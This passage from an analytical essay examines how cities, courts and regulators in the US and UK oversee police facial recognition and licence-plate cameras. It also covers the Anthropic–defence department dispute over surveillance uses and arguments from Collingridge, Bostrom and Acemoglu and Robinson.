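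The approval law mattered here because it let the council withdraw the police's authority without proving that anyone had broken a rule, even if it accepted that the police had interpreted that authority honestly. New York's inspector general, by contrast, found clear breaches of policy but could only recommend improvements.

However, San Diego's system depends on politics. The same ordinance was in force when the council approved the cameras in 2023 and 2025, and three members changed their votes only after months of public pressure or a scandal. A misuse that harmed someone less sympathetic, or that nobody reported, might not have changed any votes. Campillo also demanded an audit of how far the police had misused the cameras, but the council made its decision without waiting for one.

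### Pflugerville and the cancelled contracts

Pflugerville, a town near Austin, Texas, cancelled its $87,500 contract with Flock in August 2026 after a resident discovered that 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches of the town's cameras (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*).

One search on a shared network can cover many towns' cameras at once, which makes the total less sinister. An officer hundreds of miles away who was looking for a stolen truck may not have known that he was searching Pflugerville's data. But the town could not realistically supervise how its data was used. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1.6 million searches would keep about 165 people busy for a year, and the contract price might have paid for one or two of them.

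The resident found the problem from the search totals alone, which showed that hundreds of other agencies were using a local crime-fighting tool. This is the strongest argument for publishing search records even when few people will read them.

Los Angeles police dropped Flock too. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites an ACLU count of more than 55 localities that ended contracts with the company in the year to 14 July 2026, over concerns that federal immigration officials were getting access to the data. The ACLU campaigns against such surveillance, so it has an interest in publicising cancellations, but others can check them because they are public decisions. The count predates the votes in Pflugerville and San Diego.

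Still, those 55 localities are a small share of Flock's network. About eight times as many agencies searched Pflugerville's cameras. A town that cancels also controls only its own cameras, so its residents' cars will still appear in the database whenever they drive through a neighbouring town that has kept its cameras. By September the problem had reached Congress. *Flock’s nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* (Kimery, 2026) describes Senate testimony, cases of misuse and disclosures about the system's security that raised questions about oversight and data sharing.

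Local approval laws work best when the people who authorise a technology also control what happens to the data. This is roughly true when a city runs face searches on its own arrest photos, but not when it joins a national network of plate readers. A council could forbid outside searches, or allow them only for named crimes, but it would still rely on other agencies to say honestly why they are searching. Cancellation is a cruder remedy, and may have become popular partly because it is the one a small town can enforce.

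### Auditors and outsiders

Official auditors found some of the failures in these cities, but people outside government found many, including some of the worst. Defence lawyers discovered how the police came to arrest Williams. Garvie found the Harrelson photo, S.T.O.P. obtained the number of searches, and a resident of Pflugerville uncovered the outside agencies. In November 2025, Amnesty International announced in *USA* (2025) that it and S.T.O.P. had won thousands of records about the surveillance of protesters and communities of colour. The two groups said this surveillance included frequent use of facial recognition.

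Outsiders usually had to go to court to get police surveillance records, and the cases took years. Amnesty and S.T.O.P. fought for five years. In October 2026, *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) described another years-long case that might end with a judge holding the police commissioner in contempt. By the time such records appear, the police may have replaced the technology and the officers responsible may have retired. Still, the courts made an unwilling police department release records, which the inspector general's recommendations often had not done.

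An auditor with access to internal records can discover what outsiders can't, for example that a third of the Intelligence Division's searches lacked a supervisor's review.

The two kinds of scrutiny work better together. In August 2025, Legal Aid wrote to the inspector general, asking for an investigation of Williams's case and for the results to be published in the next POST Act audit. The report of November 2026 included the letter. This took 15 months, but because the law had given defence lawyers an official to write to, they could supply an example of what could go wrong when officers evade the rules. The arrangement resembles Braithwaite's circle of guardians, but its weakness was that nobody in the circle could order the police to change.

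Police officials sometimes admitted failures when questioned in public. At a council hearing in February 2025, a deputy commissioner acknowledged, though only in general terms, that officers had not always followed department policies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). The inspector general reported on the unreviewed searches 21 months later.

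### The evidence that cameras solve crimes

Defenders of these technologies argue that they help solve serious crimes, and that critics ignore the victims. The NYPD told FOX 5 NY that facial recognition had produced leads that identified murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people. This is plausible. Facial recognition is one of the quickest ways for a detective to identify an unknown attacker from a clear photo, and a plate reader can show where a stolen car went.

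As with the arrests that followed the Met's live alerts, however, a list of successes does not show how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or how many hours officers spent on false leads. The NYPD has not made its case easy to check, either. In their testimony at the February 2025 hearing, the police praised the facial recognition website, but council member Tiffany Cabán pointed out that its statistics dated from 2019.

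The cancellations could provide better evidence. Suppose a city solves 12% of its car thefts before it gives up plate readers and 9% afterwards, while a similar city that keeps them goes from 11% to 10%. The estimated effect of cancelling is then

(9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −2 percentage points

With 5,000 thefts a year, that would be 100 more unsolved cases. Researchers would need many pairs of cities, because one police force may lose detectives or change its priorities in the same year. They would also have to study murders and kidnappings separately, since a tool that makes little difference to car theft might help much more in the first hours after a child disappears.

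Without such studies, councils are weighing documented misuse against benefits that are probably real but of unknown size. That uncertainty does not justify ignoring the benefits, and some investigations in San Diego may take longer. But the police hold most of the records that could show how large the benefits are, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide this evidence when they ask for a renewal. An annual vote gives them a reason to do so, while New York's law does not.

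### Oversight that feeds distrust

Officials often expect oversight to improve trust. Jeanene Barrett, then New York's inspector general for the police, wrote in her office's April 2025 report that its work helps to "build stronger police-community relations". A good audit might improve trust if it found that the police followed their rules and if distrustful residents believed it. The November 2026 report did not meet both conditions, and readers with different views could each find support in it. The police could point to its finding that they largely complied with the law, while Legal Aid, according to The Chief, thought the findings confirmed its concerns.

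San Diego's review also gave people new reasons for distrust. Campillo said, "Public trust is not optional, and accountability is not negotiable," and withdrew his support until the police could demonstrate better safeguards. If residents now trust the police less because they learned how the police actually used the cameras, it would be strange to count that against the ordinance. No survey measured trust in either city immediately before and after these events, so the size of any change is unknown.

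These cases test the claim that oversight cannot work without public trust. Akerman, the lawyer for Williams, told the Amsterdam News that the police "cannot be trusted with facial recognition technology", but her organisation still supplied the inspector general with evidence. The residents who filled San Diego's council chamber also distrusted the police, as did the campaigners who spent years suing the NYPD. In all these cases, distrust of the police motivated much of the effort that made oversight work.

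But these records leave out anyone too disillusioned to take part. Those who did take part still trusted a judge, a councillor or an inspector general to take their evidence seriously. San Diego's council could switch the cameras off. In New York, Legal Aid's letter led to an investigation and 17 recommendations, which the police can reject.

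## Whether accountability can keep pace with technological change

San Diego's council withdrew its approval for licence plate readers three years after first granting it. By then, residents knew much more about how the police used the cameras, but the police had also had three years to build their work around them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

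Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies whose faults they can discover early and correct easily, rather than rely on better forecasting. Camera vans meet this standard better than face databases, which are harder to give up and can have a fault for years before anyone outside the police finds out.

### Ten years of live cameras in Britain

The Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition since 2016, at first sporadically, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*. In August 2020 Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, won a case against South Wales Police in the Court of Appeal. The judges found that the force's rules left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. But they did not forbid the technology, so forces could comply by writing more precise policies,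 and Parliament passed no law about it.

More than five years after that ruling, on 4 December 2025, the government began consulting the public about a law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks, but the response came out on 4 November 2026, almost 38 weeks after the consultation closed on 12 February. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion. The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament in mid-November.

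Police use spread in the meantime. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, and the government planned a fivefold increase in camera vans. In November the Home Office instead described an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans, which may be only part of the plan. The Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*. At that rate, it would have scanned about two million faces in the six months that the government's response was overdue.

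The Met also began to fix cameras to lampposts and other street furniture. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

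Collingridge's dilemma explains only part of this delay. In 2016 nobody could have known how often the cameras would be wrong or how police would choose their watchlists. By 2020 the Court of Appeal had identified the two main gaps in the rules, so ministers knew enough to fill them while few forces owned the equipment. They chose to wait, then expanded the technology while asking the public how to control it.

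Waiting to use the cameras can also cause harm. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, who said policing would fail "if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology". If he is right, a pause in 2020 would have harmed some victims of crime.

According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), the Scottish government intends to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployment begins. This is easier for Scotland than it would have been for England in 2016, because Scotland can study ten years of English and Welsh experience. A place that adopts a technology late can partly avoid the dilemma if earlier adopters kept good records.

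### The Thompson judgment

Courts can act without waiting for Parliament, and Shaun Thompson's case shows how quickly. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began legal action in May 2024, three months after the Met's cameras misidentified him as his brother. The High Court dismissed their claim about 23 months later, on 21 April 2026.

The Met changed its policy because of the case, before any judge heard it. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met agreed to review the policy and accepted that parts of it were not "clearly expressed". A new policy in September 2024 removed broad categories that had let officers put people on a watchlist for being victims, associates of someone else on the list or at "risk of harm". The Met also paid Thompson a settlement.

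The judges therefore ruled only on the new policy, not the one in force when officers stopped Thompson. As the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains, the claimants accepted that the police have the power to use live facial recognition, but argued that the policy left officers so much discretion that it lacked the clarity human rights law requires. The court disagreed, calling the policy's requirements "a far cry" from an officer's hunch. The policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Before each deployment, someone must assess whether it is proportionate and consider whether it could discourage lawful protest.

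Much of the public argument about the cameras never came before the judges. The claimants did not argue that scanning crowds does more harm than its benefits justify, or that the Met had breached its equality duties. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses how many questions this narrow challenge left unanswered. The claimants tried to show that the policy would permit cameras across most of London, but the judges refused to admit their expert's reports because the cameras' reach did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* quotes the judges' statement that a court is "not responsible for making political, social or economic choices". That is a proper view of a judge's job, but Parliament, which is responsible for such choices, had never voted on how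 much of a city the police may scan.

The judges also rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case. This is reasonable for a single camera, which still compares faces with a watchlist and deletes those that don't match. A large network can do more, such as following a person on the watchlist across a city, even if every camera obeys the same rules. An academic study reported by the Law Gazette in December 2025 warned that police trials could lead to the "incremental and insidious removal" of the conditions on which basic freedoms depend. A court that examines one policy at a time is poorly placed to notice such a gradual change. Thompson is seeking to appeal the ruling.

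### The regulator Britain plans to create

The proposed law would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or for certain safeguarding work. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the planned independent regulator would take over and extend the work of two existing officials, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. In extreme cases it could take action that leads a court to bar a police force from using a technology, whereas New York's inspector general can only recommend improvements.

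The Home Office says that police will be able to use facial recognition only when they believe "wanted people could be present in an area", but this proposed limit is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a watchlist contains 10,000 of London's roughly nine million residents, or about one in 900. A camera that scans 7,720 faces, as one deployment in Croydon did in January 2026, would probably capture eight or nine listed people even if police had chosen the street at random. On any busy street, officers could honestly say that wanted people might be there. The limit would be stricter if they had to show that wanted people were more likely to be on that street than on others.

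The government also wants the law to cover technologies that do not exist yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, considers it essential that Parliament can add them later. This partly addresses Collingridge's problem, because Parliament would not have to start again each time. But according to the Home Office, the framework will contain powers as well as obligations, and will support the police in adopting new tools. Adding a technology would bring it under the regulator and also give police a clearer right to use it. How quickly Parliament can add a technology therefore matters less than whether anybody must first show that it works and that its use is justified.

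Webster supports the plan but thinks it lacks detail. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he asked seven questions:

- Which safeguards will be in the Act itself, and which in a code of practice?
- What will the tests of necessity and proportionality be?
- Who will decide whether each use of a technology is effective and acceptable?
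- What will "meaningful oversight" involve in practice?
- How will national technical standards emerge?
- How will anyone enforce the rules against businesses?
- Will the new body have enough resources?

Ministers can usually revise a code much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. That helps when a new technology appears, but it also makes the rules easier to loosen, as the Home Office did with its own policy on immigration cameras. A sensible division would put the limits on who may be scanned, and for what, in the Act, and leave technical matters such as error rates and testing methods to the code. In February, Webster (2026) called the consultation a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*. If Parliament returns to the subject only once in a generation, ministers will have to use the code to deal with most of the technical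 change in between.

Regulators can act only on problems they know about, and existing regulators have sometimes learned of them late. On 5 December 2025 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned only the previous week of historical bias in the algorithm that forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. It was disappointed not to have been told earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office says that forces can start to introduce a replacement algorithm in 2027. At the 2024 rate of about 690 searches a day, police in England and Wales would run some 270,000 searches between the ICO's statement and the start of that year. The police were taking steps to reduce the bias, so many of those searches may have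 been sound, but the ICO could do nothing about searches made before it knew about the bias.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO was still calling on police in August 2026 to follow its recommendations on managing facial recognition data. Before Webster took over as commissioner in November 2025, the biometrics half of the job had been vacant for almost a year, while police use of the technology was growing. A new body would need a legal right to be told about known faults immediately and a rule requiring its top post to be filled promptly.

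The government's other police reforms could make the regulator's work easier or harder. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, will examine plans for a National Police Service to buy technology centrally, partly to achieve "more rapid deployment". If one office buys for 43 forces, the regulator can examine a product once, before any force uses it. But if the regulator misses a fault, all 43 forces will have it, and replacing the product will cost far more than it would for one force.

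### When software does the watching

The current rules are based on the assumption that people do most of the watching, with software to help them, but that is changing. Rowley wants to use AI to analyse CCTV footage, and Webster expects facial recognition to spread to existing camera networks, drones and officers' body-worn cameras.

Until recently, the cost of wages limited how much a state could watch. East Germany's Stasi employed around 90,000 full-time staff, in addition to its informers, in a country of about 16 million people. If one person can follow ten screens at a time, a city with 1,000 cameras needs 100 people on duty at every hour, or about 500 staff once shifts, weekends and holidays are included. At £40,000 each, they would cost £20 million a year. Software that cost a penny for each hour of footage would do the same work for less than £90,000 a year. These prices are invented,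 but a gap anywhere near that size would remove a limit on surveillance that legislatures never had to put into law.

Staff can also refuse to take part, or tell somebody. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal programme has a 1% chance of reporting it, and that they decide independently. With 500 staff, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

With five engineers running the software, it is about 5%. Neither figure is realistic, because people influence one another, but automation leaves fewer insiders who could report an unlogged search.

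Software also has advantages over human watchers. It does not look up an ex-wife's new partner out of jealousy, and overseers can use it to check for abuse. An inspector who samples a year's face searches will probably miss any one abusive search, whereas a program that could read case files might compare every search with the investigation that supposedly required it. People would have to check what the program flagged, because it would make mistakes. But if inspectors had access to the files and enough money for the software, it could give them some of the speed that police forces are gaining.

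### Anthropic and the US defence department

If human staff no longer act as a restraint, the company that supplies the software might. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried this in early 2026. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, but refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal.

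After neither side gave way, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, leaving the company with only part of the protection it wanted.

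The disagreement was largely about whether the law had kept up with the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement on 26 February that American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because the law was written when nobody could combine records this way cheaply.

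The department also had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and a military that needs a supplier's permission for each kind of operation has given away part of its authority. A company's restrictions are also a fragile protection for the public. Anthropic could change its terms, and the government could turn to a competitor, as it did within hours, when OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but citizens cannot enforce a contract between a company and a military. Similarly, Singapore's TraceTogether users could not enforce a minister's assurance until Parliament made it law.

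### Bostrom's case for more surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that dangerous technology could develop faster than surveillance, whereas most people who worry about pace fear that surveillance will develop faster than the law. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that lets almost anybody destroy a city, as in his imaginary world where people can make nuclear weapons from ordinary materials. He hypothesises that if invention continues, humanity will eventually reach some capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes in advance and at acting together.

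Ordinary policing might not be enough to protect against a weapon that could destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80, and the destruction of 80 cities could end civilisation. To show what near-perfect prevention might require, Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers look at anything suspicious. He does not recommend building it now, and he warns that it could help a despotic government keep power and that preparing such a system in advance is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on.

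Critics think he gives that risk too little weight. Émile Torres, writing in Aeon in 2021, cited the proposal as an example of what people become willing to consider when they weigh every cost against the survival of humanity. In Collingridge's terms, total surveillance would be among the hardest technologies to correct. Adopting it by mistake might be permanent, because a government that could watch everyone could also identify anyone who tried to reform it.

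It is also difficult to pick out the few dangerous people. Even if the software caught all 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people worldwide, so 99% of its suspects would be harmless. Officers in every country would have to investigate all the suspects fast enough to stop the real attackers, without using the system for anything else.

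Bostrom could reply that all this might still be better than the loss of civilisation, and in his imaginary world it might be. But his argument depends on a threat of that size and on the absence of gentler means, such as controlling the necessary materials or slowing dangerous research. It does not justify using cameras to find shoplifters or people who have overstayed a visa. If a government invokes a catastrophic threat, the sensible response is to ask for evidence of the threat and for a law that limits the new power to dealing with it.

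### Growing the state and its overseers together

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. In their account, people live in fear of one another or under oppressive custom when the state is too weak, and in fear of the state when it is much stronger than society. State and society must both keep gaining strength to maintain that balance. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

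This suggests that a rough test of British policy is whether oversight grows as fast as surveillance. If the number of camera vans rises fivefold while the regulator's staff only doubles, the number of staff per van falls by 60%. A government that wanted to stay in the corridor would link the two, for instance by making funding for new vans conditional on funding for inspectors. It would also protect campaigners, journalists and defence lawyers, who uncovered much of what went wrong in American cities, because the checks Acemoglu and Robinson describe include society's ability to organise as well as official bodies.

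The theory is a weak guide to action because it rests on broad historical comparisons and gives no unit for measuring the power of a state against that of a society. After a country has lost its liberty, it is always possible to say that society fell behind, but this is much harder to see while it is happening. Counting inspectors and searches is a poor substitute for such a unit, though it is better than no measure.

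Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right, governments have longer to prepare than the pace of new models suggests.

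The spread of police cameras partly supports this. Ten years after the Met first used live facial recognition, fewer than a third of forces in England and Wales had it. Forces had to find money, train officers and survive court cases. But some of these obstacles are disappearing, because some councils' cameras can already scan faces and central buying would spare each force from having to choose a system. Slow adoption also helps only if the government uses the time. More than five years passed between the Bridges ruling and the government's consultation, and any police force that scans faces on a high street this Christmas will still be following rules that the police wrote.
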